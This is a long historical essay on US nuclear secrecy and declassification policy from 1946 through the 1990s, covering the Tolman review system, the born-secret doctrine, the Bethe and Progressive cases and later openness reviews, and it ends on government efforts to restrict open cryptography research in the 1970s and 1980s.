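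The committee partly reversed the choices made for the Smyth Report. Groves had allowed the nuclear physics and cut the chemistry and metallurgy. For the dozen or so most sensitive materials, the committee recommended releasing most of the chemistry and metallurgy immediately and holding back most of the nuclear properties. The reversal was limited, because Smyth had already left out the numbers. It seems to have come from a change in criteria, since Groves had asked whether an outsider could do the work, while the committee asked whether the facts would help science more than they would help someone make bombs.

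### A paper goes through review

The committee proposed a declassification guide that would tell reviewers what they could release and what must stay secret, and it proposed that scientists check documents against the guide. Truman and Groves approved the plan in March 1946, and the army issued the guide on 30 March. The guide was itself secret, because a precise list of what to hide would show a rival what mattered. Reviewers received only the parts for their own fields. FAS's *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online* notes that the committee's reports stayed classified until the 1970s.

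Suppose that in the summer of 1946 a physicist at one of the project's laboratories wants to publish her measurement of how strongly a certain isotope absorbs neutrons. Her value is accurate to 2 percent, while one published in a journal before the war was accurate to about 10 percent.

A scientist's laboratory director reads her paper first. He checks it against the declassification guide and makes sure it won't damage the government's patents. He then sends it to a Responsible Reviewer, a scientist from one of the major laboratories who knows the field. If the two disagree, a Senior Responsible Reviewer decides. If they agree the paper is safe, the director recommends release to the District Declassification Officer in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who makes the final decision.

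The guide might not tell a reviewer whether a more precise value still needed protection when the rough one was already public. Manley reports that reviewers spent a lot of time, often fruitlessly, on questions like this and on whether a rival would trust a number more because it came from the bomb project. Some reviewers argued that a laboratory's interest in a topic was a clue to American plans. Others answered that a competent rival would recognize a useful number wherever it came from. Reviewers also argued about whether collecting published facts in one volume did more harm than leaving them scattered.

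At first, army officers refused to release any item that the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several scientists complained to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, that the guide was meant to give broad guidance and leave the details to reviewers, and they won. Groves also appointed four Senior Responsible Reviewers, one for each main part of the project, with Manley covering weapons. After their first meeting, in August 1946, they told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two was bad for the country.

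By the end of 1946 the system had released about 500 documents. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account by the Energy Department's technical information office, notes that many outside scientists thought this insignificant. Output rose in 1947, when about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. Authors and directors presumably submitted mostly papers they expected to pass, so the high approval rate is weak evidence that the reviewers were generous.

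Technical papers had a fairly clear route to publication, but essays on atomic policy had a much harder one. Manley gave the example of an imaginary project employee who writes about the hydrogen bomb and carefully avoids secrets. He wrote that the essay might eventually come out "if it has not expired along the route". After the classification office checks the technical content, nine other offices and divisions may comment. The essay then goes to the commissioners, who may consult a congressional committee, the military and the State Department. If they still disagree, it can go to the President.

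### Born secret

While the reviewers were starting work, Congress was deciding who would control atomic energy. Many project scientists campaigned for civilian control and for freedom to do basic research. They largely achieved the first aim when the Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, moved the programme from the army to a five-member civilian commission. Smyth doubted that the public debate behind the Act could have happened if less information had been available.

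The scientists did much less well on secrecy. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, separated "basic scientific information", which could be shared freely, from "related technical information", which the government could restrict. Legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States, and Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough. The final version dropped the distinction. It kept a clause encouraging the free exchange of ideas in science, but made defence and security the paramount aim.

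The Act defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the commission had decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The definition reached far beyond weapons and would cover a better way to run a power station, along with much of the physics behind it.

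The definition doesn't mention who produced the data. Congress reasoned that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable, and that a new discovery might be too dangerous to leave unprotected until an official noticed it and stamped it secret. Such a discovery would be equally dangerous whether it came from Los Alamos or a private laboratory. This reasoning led to the doctrine that nuclear information is born secret. Under it, a private physicist could lawfully work out something about bombs and then break the law by telling a colleague. Without a clearance, she might not even be allowed to keep her own notes. The government first defended the doctrine in court in 1979, and people have since asked whether it could cover what an AI model writes.

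The Act also reversed the burden of proof. The Tolman committee had weighed benefits against risks, but the commission could now release data only if it found that publication would not harm security. One of its early directors of classification thought this was hard to conclude about almost anything, since most technical facts help a rival a little.

In practice the commission kept the Tolman committee's policy and found ways around the strict standard. In September 1948 it listed areas of research that laboratory directors could treat as unclassified from the start, including most work on the lighter elements. Manley called work in these areas "born declassified". The list spared authors the suspicion that all their work was secret until somebody cleared it. In 1949 the commission's laboratories released 1,250 papers, 60 percent of which never went through the central office.

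Reviewers could also use the system to hide embarrassing information. The Tolman committee had put nearly all medical research in Class I. Yet in 1947 and 1948 commission officials told the classification staff not to release documents on wartime experiments that had exposed people to radiation. Quist, citing a 1995 federal inquiry, lists their reasons, which included public relations and possible lawsuits. None of these was among the committee's three grounds for secrecy. Because insiders applied a secret guide, such misuse was hard for anyone else to detect.

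### Advisers and the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act gave the new commission a General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and Manley served as secretary. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley's Interview (1985)*, he recalled that every member had worked on the Manhattan Project, but only one of the five commissioners, Bacher, had. The committee therefore looked for problems without waiting to be asked. Manley went to Washington a week or two before each meeting and asked staff in every division, and their secretaries, what was worrying them. He made sure the committee took up anything the commission had missed. He was describing his own achievement decades later, but the advisers did have more experience, which gave them great influence over laboratories, reactors and production. He didn't remember the commission asking the committee how the military should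 use the weapons.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. The advisers considered whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times more powerful. At the end of October they recommended against it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in a minority statement, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. Almost all of this debate was secret, so the advisers couldn't publicly explain their objections.

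Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, sat in 1950 on a subcommittee that helped the commission's reviewers judge papers in nuclear theory. He wrote an article for that year's April issue of *Scientific American* arguing that the country should reconsider its decision on the bomb. He had sent a draft to colleagues, and the commission saw it through them. By the time officials telegraphed the magazine to stop publication, the printers had run off 3,000 copies.

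According to Scientific American's own account, by the historian Alfred McCoy, editor Gerard Piel asked the commission which passages were the problem. The commission replied that naming them could itself compromise security. After a closed meeting, it accepted cuts of several sentences, which the magazine considered "ritual deletions". The printers melted down the type for the deleted lines, and security officers had the 3,000 copies burned. Piel feared that someone would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, so he called the *New York Times*, which reported the burning on its front page on 1 April.

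Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reports that Piel said the deleted passages included information that others had already published. If so, the commission may have been worried that the information was coming from Bethe. The press had published many guesses about the hydrogen bomb, and a statement from a physicist with access to the secret work could tell a foreign reader which guesses were right. Manley mentions that reviewers often debated this problem. The commission applied similar reasoning to its own scientists that spring, ordering them not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the bomb, because their remarks might seem to carry its approval.

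This is a reasonable concern, but burning the magazine was a poor way to deal with it. Foreign intelligence officers who had paid no attention to Bethe's article now knew that it had contained something the commission wanted to hide, and could search earlier publications for it. Georgy Flerov had drawn a similar inference eight years before from the absence of published research. The deletions also left Bethe's political argument in print and brought it far more readers.

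Individual scientists also came under pressure. The FBI looked into Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, among others. Schneir and Schneir write in *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* that Lewis Strauss, one of the first atomic energy commissioners, wanted to show Bethe part of a captured spy's technical confession because he believed it would "straighten Bethe out".

### The case for tighter secrecy

In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs confessed to the British authorities that he was a spy. The commission learned of it on 2 February, days after Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb. Anyone who wanted stricter rules now had a strong case. The Tolman committee itself had accepted close control if war was likely within five or ten years. Five years later the Soviet Union had the bomb, and by July 1950 American troops were fighting in Korea.

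By 1950 the Soviet Union had also become able to act on a hint about how to build a hydrogen bomb, so each year of lead time was worth more. In 1945 such a hint would have been of little use to it, because it couldn't yet build the fission bomb needed to ignite a hydrogen bomb. The senior reviewers' remark about facts of nature was little reassurance, because a weapon design is a set of engineering choices, and a rival that understands all the physics may still take years to find a good one.

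These arguments support guarding weapon designs and the people who know them much more strongly than they support withholding papers. Fuchs had a clearance and took what he gave the Soviet Union from inside the project, so prepublication review would not have stopped him. Once Smyth knew what the spies had done, he no longer doubted that he had been right to publish his report.

The commission's policy mostly followed this division. Fuchs's exposure led it to share far less atomic information with Britain, and it kept weapons information secret. But in June 1950, four months after the exposure, the commission declared that basic science should be open unless it related directly to weapons. For anything in between, it asked whether release would help the American programme more than an enemy's. The Energy Department later stated that all basic science in the field had been declassified by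 1953.

Oppenheimer did not fare so well. When he lost his clearance in 1954, his advice against the hydrogen bomb was among the charges.

### What the 1954 Act opened

By then the main pressure for openness came from companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations. They couldn't design reactors without Restricted Data, and the 1946 Act didn't provide for commercial access. Since 1951 the commission had let some firms join study groups, but there were only 18 of these by the end of 1954. President Eisenhower also wanted to share civilian nuclear technology abroad, under the Atoms for Peace plan he had presented to the United Nations in December 1953.

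The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the born-secret doctrine and almost the same definition of Restricted Data. But the commission could now declassify data if publication posed no "undue risk" to security, so it could accept a small risk for a large benefit. The Act added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information, and required the commission to review its secrets and classification guides continuously. It also let the commission and the Defense Department move information on the military use of weapons into a separate category, later called Formerly Restricted Data, which officers could see with ordinary military clearances.

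The most useful changes for companies were administrative. In April 1955 the commission began issuing access permits, which let firms use Restricted Data on civilian applications in their own business. A new "L" clearance, which required only a check of government records, gave employees access to the least sensitive level. That month the commission also began declassifying most civilian reactor technology, and according to the Energy Department, it had released all of it by 1959.

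Reactors make plutonium, so helping a country build one also brings it closer to a bomb. Congress had refused to take that risk in 1946, but the 1954 Act relied on safeguards, such as rules against military use, to keep civilian reactor programs from producing weapons. By January 1960 nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium was unclassified. Power companies needed this information, but it was equally useful to anyone separating plutonium for a weapon.

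## Advisers argue for fewer nuclear secrets, 1955–1997

By 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission had released nearly all its basic science and was starting to release reactor technology. It had more trouble deciding whether to keep secret the technologies that nobody had yet made to work well. Controlled fusion might produce electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and the gas centrifuge might enrich uranium cheaply. The commission opened fusion research in 1958 and began to close centrifuge research in 1960. Charles Marshall, its director of classification, presented the plan to open fusion and later argued for secrecy on the centrifuge.

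### Fusion opens, the centrifuge closes

American fusion research was code-named Project Sherwood. A fusion reactor would give off neutrons, which can turn uranium into plutonium, so there was a military reason to keep the research secret. But nobody knew how to build such a reactor. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and physicists couldn't hold the plasma in place for long enough.

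In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov described his country's fusion experiments in a lecture at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. Soon afterwards Edward Teller went from a secret conference in Tennessee on Sherwood, the US fusion project, to an open meeting in Chicago, where he gave a paper containing much background that, according to TIME, was new to most outsiders. That June the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to declassify the project (Atomic Energy Commission, 1956).

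In September 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission voted to open fusion research, with only its chairman, Lewis Strauss, opposed. According to the minutes, *Meeting No. 1228* (1956), Harold Vance said the purpose was to bring in more scientists, which would raise the chance of a major discovery or shorten the wait for a working reactor. Willard Libby, a chemist, believed the commission could release basic information and still protect the technology. He cited the Smyth Report, which had published the basic theory of gaseous diffusion, the main American method of enriching uranium. Strauss asked whether that release had improved the American process, and Libby thought it had. Strauss answered that the Russians had probably based their own process on it.

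The motion was to release all basic information unless it was critical to building a reactor, and to keep the critical technology secret. It also required British agreement, since Britain had its own fusion programme. The two countries adopted a joint guide in January 1958. On 30 August they gave up the distinction between basic information and critical technology and declassified their whole programmes. Strauss, who now led the American delegation to a United Nations conference in Geneva, announced this with his British counterpart. *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, a newspaper report from Geneva, added that foreign scientists would be able to study at some of the research centres.

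More scientists joined fusion research, as Vance had wanted, and some of the most useful were Soviet. In 1969 a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed that a Soviet machine called a tokamak held much hotter plasma than Western machines did. Laboratories around the world then switched to tokamaks, though a fusion power station was still very far off. Laser fusion, which heats and compresses small pellets of fuel, remained partly secret because it shares some physics with hydrogen bombs. The commission was still revising its secrecy rules for laser fusion in 1974.

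A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them in a cascade. A commission official told Congress that such a plant could make reactor fuel or, with different plumbing, material for bombs.

The Atomic Energy Commission was not very interested in centrifuges at first. In November 1954 a committee of advisers recommended an orderly programme to develop them, but according to a later commission paper, nobody carried it out. The United States had no foreseeable need for another enrichment plant, and officials expected centrifuges to cost more than gaseous diffusion. They paid for a modest project at the University of Virginia instead.

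*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) traces the change of mind to Gernot Zippe. The Soviet Union had taken Zippe prisoner during the war, and he and the German physicist Max Steenbeck began to solve mechanical problems there that the Manhattan Project had failed to solve. After his release, Zippe came to Virginia and repeated the work on an unclassified project. According to an archive's summary of *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* (Marshall, 1959), the classification director warned in December 1959 that an open design could let an unfriendly country separate uranium with little energy.

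Union Carbide, a commission contractor, estimated in a February 1960 study that producing bomb material with centrifuges would take about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for a country such as Brazil, and eight for one such as Egypt, which would need outside help. A small centrifuge plant would run on about four megawatts of electricity, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds or even thousands, so a centrifuge plant would be much easier to hide.

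Secrecy held back the fusion programme, which was stuck and needed new ideas, but secrecy about centrifuges seemed to do the United States little harm because it already had its diffusion plants. A centrifuge leak was also more dangerous. A rival with a good centrifuge could make a bomb, whereas one who learned an American fusion secret in 1958 would still have been unable to produce power. Officials also had different rivals in mind. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, told a congressional committee that it "isn't the Soviets we're worried about" and named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina. When a senator asked how secret the centrifuge could be if the Russians already had it, McCone conceded that controlling it might be almost impossible, but thought it was "worth trying".

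The United States could not keep centrifuge research secret by itself, because the best of it was being done in West Germany and the Netherlands. German officials said their law would not let them classify their work if the British or Dutch left theirs open, so each government's secrecy depended on the others'. The Germans had already published a lot, but Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch project, thought there was still something to protect because nobody had published the practical know-how for building the machines. By 1961 the four governments had reached what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement to classify new work.

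Early in the effort to classify the centrifuge, a trade newsletter printed an accurate account of the confidential talks. A furious German diplomat said that if this was classification, his government might be better off without it. In October the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Burr notes that such coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

After that, American officials let very few people learn about centrifuge work. In the mid-to-late 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private centrifuge research, and they did. At the end of 1966 only 495 Americans had clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and over 500,000 for nuclear weapons.

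About 15 years after the agreement, the metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole the European technology for Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran. Iran's centrifuge programme confirmed what Union Carbide had said about small hidden plants by staying largely secret until 2002, according to the National Security Archive.

Fifteen years is longer than Union Carbide thought even the weakest countries would need, so the secrecy may have delayed them by several years. But some of those countries may never have tried. Getting equipment was also a serious obstacle. Burr points out that Khan's designs were not enough for Pakistan, which had to buy parts through secret procurement networks, so export controls probably account for some of the delay.

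The secrecy became more expensive once companies wanted to build commercial plants. In 1972 the British, Dutch and German partners in Urenco, a joint enrichment company, asked for looser rules. Two years later their governments moved some of the technology into a less strictly guarded category, and in 1978 the United States did the same to reduce construction costs at a plant planned for Ohio.

### The Seitz task force

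In late 1969 the Defense Science Board set up a task force on secrecy, chaired by Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had recently been president of the National Academy of Sciences. The other eight members included Teller and Gerald Tape, a former atomic energy commissioner. They were defence insiders, and several had spent much of their careers on secret work. The task force considered all the Defense Department's scientific and technical information, nuclear and non-nuclear.

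Their July 1970 report, published by the Defense Science Board (1970), gives two slightly different estimates of how long secrets last. In the summary, they write that classified information is unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that it is more reasonable to assume others will learn it in as little as one. Later they guess that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but warn against relying on more than one year for anything vital.

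These were guesses by experienced people, and the report supports them with examples but no survey. One example is that neither Britain nor China was "long delayed" in developing hydrogen weapons. China tested its first in 1967, almost 15 years after the first American test but less than three years after testing its own first atomic bomb. American secrecy may have done little to hold China back once it had the necessary physicists and industry, but this doesn't mean that a secret lasts only a few years against a country that is far behind.

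The task force's proposed cut of perhaps 90 percent would come from classifying technical information less often and for a shorter time. Most research and early development would be open. Secrecy would begin when a weapon approached the blueprint stage, and officials would reduce or cancel it after deployment, because too many people would know the details by then. Every decision to classify would need a written justification and an expiry date, usually one to five years away. Under the existing schedule, a Top Secret technical document could take 12 years to become public.

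Under these rules, engineers developing a new radar, for example, could publish their early experiments on how its signals behave. The department would classify the detailed drawings and production methods while it prepared to build the radar, then review them once the armed forces were using it. It would still keep secret any weakness an enemy could exploit.

The members wanted strict secrecy for some things, including war plans and intelligence sources. They also expected a smaller secrecy system to protect its secrets better, because people would respect the rules more and staff could give each secret more thought.

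Some members of the task force wanted to go much further, believing the country would gain more than it lost from complete openness in all areas, even if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate. The task force accepted that they might be right but called complete openness "not a practical proposal at the present time" because it thought the public and Congress would not accept it. It did not object that openness would be too dangerous.

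Advocates of openness argued in part that secrecy mainly stops friends too scrupulous to spy and countries too incompetent to succeed, and that neither is a serious threat. This argument is hard to reconcile with the centrifuge policy, which targeted countries less technically skilled than the Soviet Union. Seitz's group was thinking mostly about a rival superpower, and its estimate of one to five years is much more convincing for that case.

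Little changed after the report. The task force had partly expected this, writing of "deeply ingrained attitudes" and noting that Congress cared mainly about keeping information from other countries. It had also left the detailed steps to the Defense Department, whose officials had little reason to take them. In 1958, a congressional subcommittee had found that the department punished people for classifying too little but not for classifying too much, according to *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, an appendix to a later commission's report. Even with the task force's written justifications and deadlines, officials could still lose their jobs for releasing something harmful and risked almost nothing by keeping harmless information secret.

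The government revised the classification system after newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. President Nixon's new order introduced automatic declassification, but even documents at the lowest level, Confidential, had to wait six years. The agencies that classified documents also supplied the members of the committee that settled disputes. *Toward an Open Advisory System* quotes Congressman William Moorhead, who called the order "a document written by classifiers for classifiers".

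The Atomic Energy Commission tried to declassify documents faster, and the resulting errors gave critics of openness a good argument. Between 1971 and 1978 the commission and its successors reviewed about 2.8 million documents and declassified slightly more than half. At Los Alamos, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or about 470 per person per day. Some reviewers judged documents outside their own fields, and the commission had dropped its usual requirement of a second review. In May 1978 a man without a clearance found, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, a report that contained significant secret information about weapon design. Congress's auditors later put the error rate for documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 at 6 percent. The Energy Department estimated the rate for the whole programme at 1 to 3 percent, according to Quist.

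Even 1 percent would be more than 14,000 documents. The department decided to treat everything the programme had declassified as secret again until somebody could recheck it, but any rival who had already copied a report would still have it.

### The *Progressive* case

The same man found another misfiled report in May 1979. This time he was searching on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union, which was helping to defend a magazine the government had sued.

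Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot, had written an article about how the hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. He pieced together his account from encyclopaedias, textbooks, government publications, visits to weapons factories and interviews with people in the industry. He said that he had used no classified documents.

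An academic reader passed a draft to the Energy Department, and the magazine asked the department to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication. The born-secret doctrine applied even if Morland had worked everything out himself.

Scientists gave sworn statements for both sides. Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb the commission had censored in 1950, supported the government. He swore that the magazine's article correctly described essential features of the weapon that the public literature did not reveal. Cabinet members added that publication would help more countries acquire the bomb. For the magazine, Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, swore that a competent physicist could derive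 the ideas from published material. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, also disputed the government's account of the danger. Postol and three Argonne colleagues later wrote *Born Secret*, a book about the case.

The experts disagreed mainly about lead time. They all knew a good deal of physics, and some knew the secret itself, but their knowledge made it harder to judge what an outsider could work out. Clues can look obvious to someone who already knows the answer. But a weapons scientist who has seen only secret documents on a subject may not know how much of it is already in print. Morland's article was some evidence for the defence, since he had little scientific training and had got far enough to alarm the government.

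Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a set of instructions and that a country would still need advanced industry to build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one faster, and he saw no good reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Warren said that case was different because the papers were historical and no statute had authorised the government to stop their publication, while the Atomic Energy Act allowed courts to block the release of Restricted Data.

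He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. On 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction. His reasoning depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome would be and very little on how likely the article was to cause it, so a judge could use it to stop almost any article about a sufficiently terrible weapon.

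The defence asked Warren to lift the injunction after the discovery in the Los Alamos library, but he refused. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been following the case, put much of the same information in a letter, which a small newspaper in Madison printed on 16 September. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

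An appeals court heard arguments but never ruled, so whether the Constitution allows this kind of prior restraint remains unsettled. According to Quist, the case is the only one in which the government has gone to court to enforce the secrecy of Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

The lawsuit had done some of the damage that the government feared from the article. Before March, Morland's account was an amateur's guess. Officials then went to court and said publicly that it contained real secrets, and Bethe vouched for its physics in a statement.

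Experts face this problem whenever somebody asks them about a secret. If a foreign weapons designer thinks four approaches are equally likely to be the American one, a cleared expert who confirms one lets her drop the other three. If he says that one is wrong, the chance of each remaining approach rises from a quarter to a third. If he corrects false claims but refuses to discuss true ones, she can identify the right approach from his refusal once she notices the pattern. The only safe policy is to refuse comment on every claim, even absurd ones.

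A government can't follow this policy and also win a lawsuit to stop an article, because it must give the court evidence that the article is dangerous. Scientists defending a publication have a similar problem. To prove that a fact is already public, they must show where it was published, which tells readers which of many conflicting published claims to believe. The Argonne physicists complained to a senator that the government's court papers had revealed sensitive information. The Energy Department classified their letter, but a student newspaper printed it.

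Hansen's letter is poor evidence of how long the secret would have lasted if the government had ignored Morland, because the case had drawn attention to the secret and attracted people who wanted to find it.

### High fences around narrow areas

By the early 1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the Energy Department had a large backlog of old secrets. An internal study that began in 1990 recommended keeping the Restricted Data system but no longer applying it to privately produced information. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced what she called the largest declassification in the department's history. Among other things, it revealed 204 nuclear tests that the government had never made public. She then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the department's secrecy rules.

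The academy's August 1995 report recommended strict security around a few sharply defined areas and little or no classification elsewhere. Officials often describe this as high fences around narrow areas. The reasoning is similar to Seitz's. A department has a limited number of reviewers and guards, and if they must protect millions of harmless documents, they have less time for the dangerous ones.

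The academy also wanted anyone who argued for secrecy to carry the burden of proof. It said officials should classify information only if the damage from release demonstrably outweighed both the public benefit and the cost of keeping it secret. This would have reversed the Atomic Energy Act's presumption of secrecy.

The Energy Department began its own review in 1995, with about 50 people in seven working groups. Each group met for only four to six days in total and mainly revised drafts written by the department's Office of Declassification, which limited how independent their advice could be. Their report, dated January 1997, set out 21 principles for deciding what to protect.

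| Subject | What the 1997 review recommended |
|---|---|
| Basic science | Keep open unless release would significantly help someone gain or improve a nuclear weapon |
| Environment, safety and health | Classify only if security clearly outweighs the public's need to know |
| Production of bomb material | Classify whatever could materially help another country |
| Weapon design and test data | Guard closely |
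| Confirmation that a design approach works | Guard closely, even though the approach may have appeared in print |
| Obsolete American technology | Sometimes keep secret, because terrorists or less advanced countries could use it |

The fifth row concerns the problem from the *Progressive* case. The group stated separately that a leak does not necessarily justify declassifying information, because an official release would confirm the leaked version.

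Seitz's task force wanted most technical secrets to expire within five years, since a capable rival would probably have them by then. The 1997 group, in the last row, was more concerned about terrorists and countries without nuclear weapons, for whom a design from the 1950s could still be a major advance. It believed secrecy could delay a country's first bomb but not prevent it, and could make more advanced weapons much slower and more expensive to develop.

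The group wanted "higher fences" around 137 topics, but it listed them in a secret annex, so outsiders can't judge how narrow the restricted area was. Many other topics became public. The department had already estimated that it had released about half its information on uranium enrichment by 1989 and half its information on weapon technology by 1993. By 2001 its public list of declassified topics was more than 150 pages long. In *Responsible Openness*, an outside advisory panel commended the department for its progress.

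Quist, who wrote the classifiers' manual and generally took their side, was more critical. He thought that only four of the 21 principles were specific enough to count as policy. He also objected that when the group recommended further study of a topic, the department sometimes released it without studying it adequately. He gave no examples, perhaps because naming a mistaken release would direct readers to the information, so nobody without a clearance can check whether he was right. He was more positive about the mass reviews of old documents after 1993 and reported few problems up to then. Unlike the reviews of the 1970s, most of these required two people to read each document.

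Congress worried that reviewers might not recognise nuclear secrets in other agencies' files. In 1998 it required checks for Restricted Data before those agencies released old records, which slowed the release of many documents unrelated to weapons. Later editions of the department's list of declassified topics were for official use only.

The 1997 group had also recommended abolishing the born-secret doctrine and letting the Energy Secretary decide which information to restrict, but Congress did not change the law. In 1998 the department made more limited changes through new rules, which required officials to favour release if they significantly doubted the need for secrecy, although Quist questioned whether the Atomic Energy Act allowed this. The rules also required the secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally before the department treated a private party's work as Restricted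 Data. The secretary first used this power in June 2001, to restrict privately developed information about a laser method of enriching uranium.

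## Cryptography and open university research, 1975–2000

Until the 1970s, almost all serious American research on codes took place inside the military and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones. When university researchers took up the subject, the agency had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to stop them from publishing. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie and the computer scientist Susan Landau later wrote that the government tried to obtain the same born-secret control over cryptography. It never succeeded, so it relied on export law, patent law, research grants and persuasion.

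### Public-key encryption

Older codes use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people have to exchange a key safely before they can write to each other. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, both at Stanford, published a way around this. Ralph Merkle at Berkeley had also been working on one. Each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. In April 1977 three computer scientists at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, found a practical method, now called RSA. It works because computers can multiply two large prime numbers quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product.

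In a small example of RSA, the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send her the number 4, you calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. She raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. She found her private exponent, 7, by calculating (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and looking for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by 3 and divides by 20. An eavesdropper would need the two primes to calculate 7 this way. Anyone can factor 33, but as Landau explained in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983), the best methods of the time couldn't feasibly factor the product of two 50-digit primes.

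Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) lists three reasons for the NSA to worry about this research. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency would struggle to break, they might learn that their existing codes were weak, and published research might expose weaknesses in American codes. Code machines also stay in service for decades. The United States was still using some equipment from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing systems to last until 2030.

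The agency could not easily argue this case in public, because to prove that a paper would deprive the country of intelligence, it would have had to reveal whose messages it was reading.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium at Cornell University with several papers on new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, then wrote to warn the institute that presenting the papers might break the law on arms exports. The government counted cryptography as a munition, and foreigners could learn about it from the talks and the printed proceedings. Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter for *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written as a private citizen, and a Senate committee later agreed.

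Rivest stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers. At Stanford, a university lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted him, but couldn't pay his fine or go to prison for him. Hellman presented his graduate students' work at the symposium himself, because the university would have found it harder to justify defending the students. The government did nothing, and MIT resumed mailing the paper. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed.

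The government had a stronger legal basis for restricting patent applications. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university's Milwaukee campus. About six months later, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order. He risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reasons or end date and didn't mention an appeal. His chancellor protested, newspapers took up the story, and the government withdrew the order in June 1978, blaming a "bureaucratic snafu". Davida received his patent in 1980.

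In April 1978, three engineers in Seattle received a similar order covering a cheap voice scrambler, which, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, they had designed for citizens' band and marine radio. The government did not lift the order until October.

Most inventors under secrecy orders got no such attention. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that between 4,100 and 5,100 orders had been in force at any time over the previous two decades. Until March 1979, a wartime emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 had let agencies keep old orders in force without review. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. In one case, the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing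 tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order on their patent application lasted until 1975.

Defence agencies often let junior staff decide when to request a secrecy order, which led to an embarrassing mistake in 1987. Shamir, by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had applied with Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat for a US patent on a way to prove your identity without revealing the secret that proves it. A smart card, for instance, would answer a series of random challenges that only the holder of the secret could reliably answer. An eavesdropper couldn't reuse recorded answers because the next challenges would be different.

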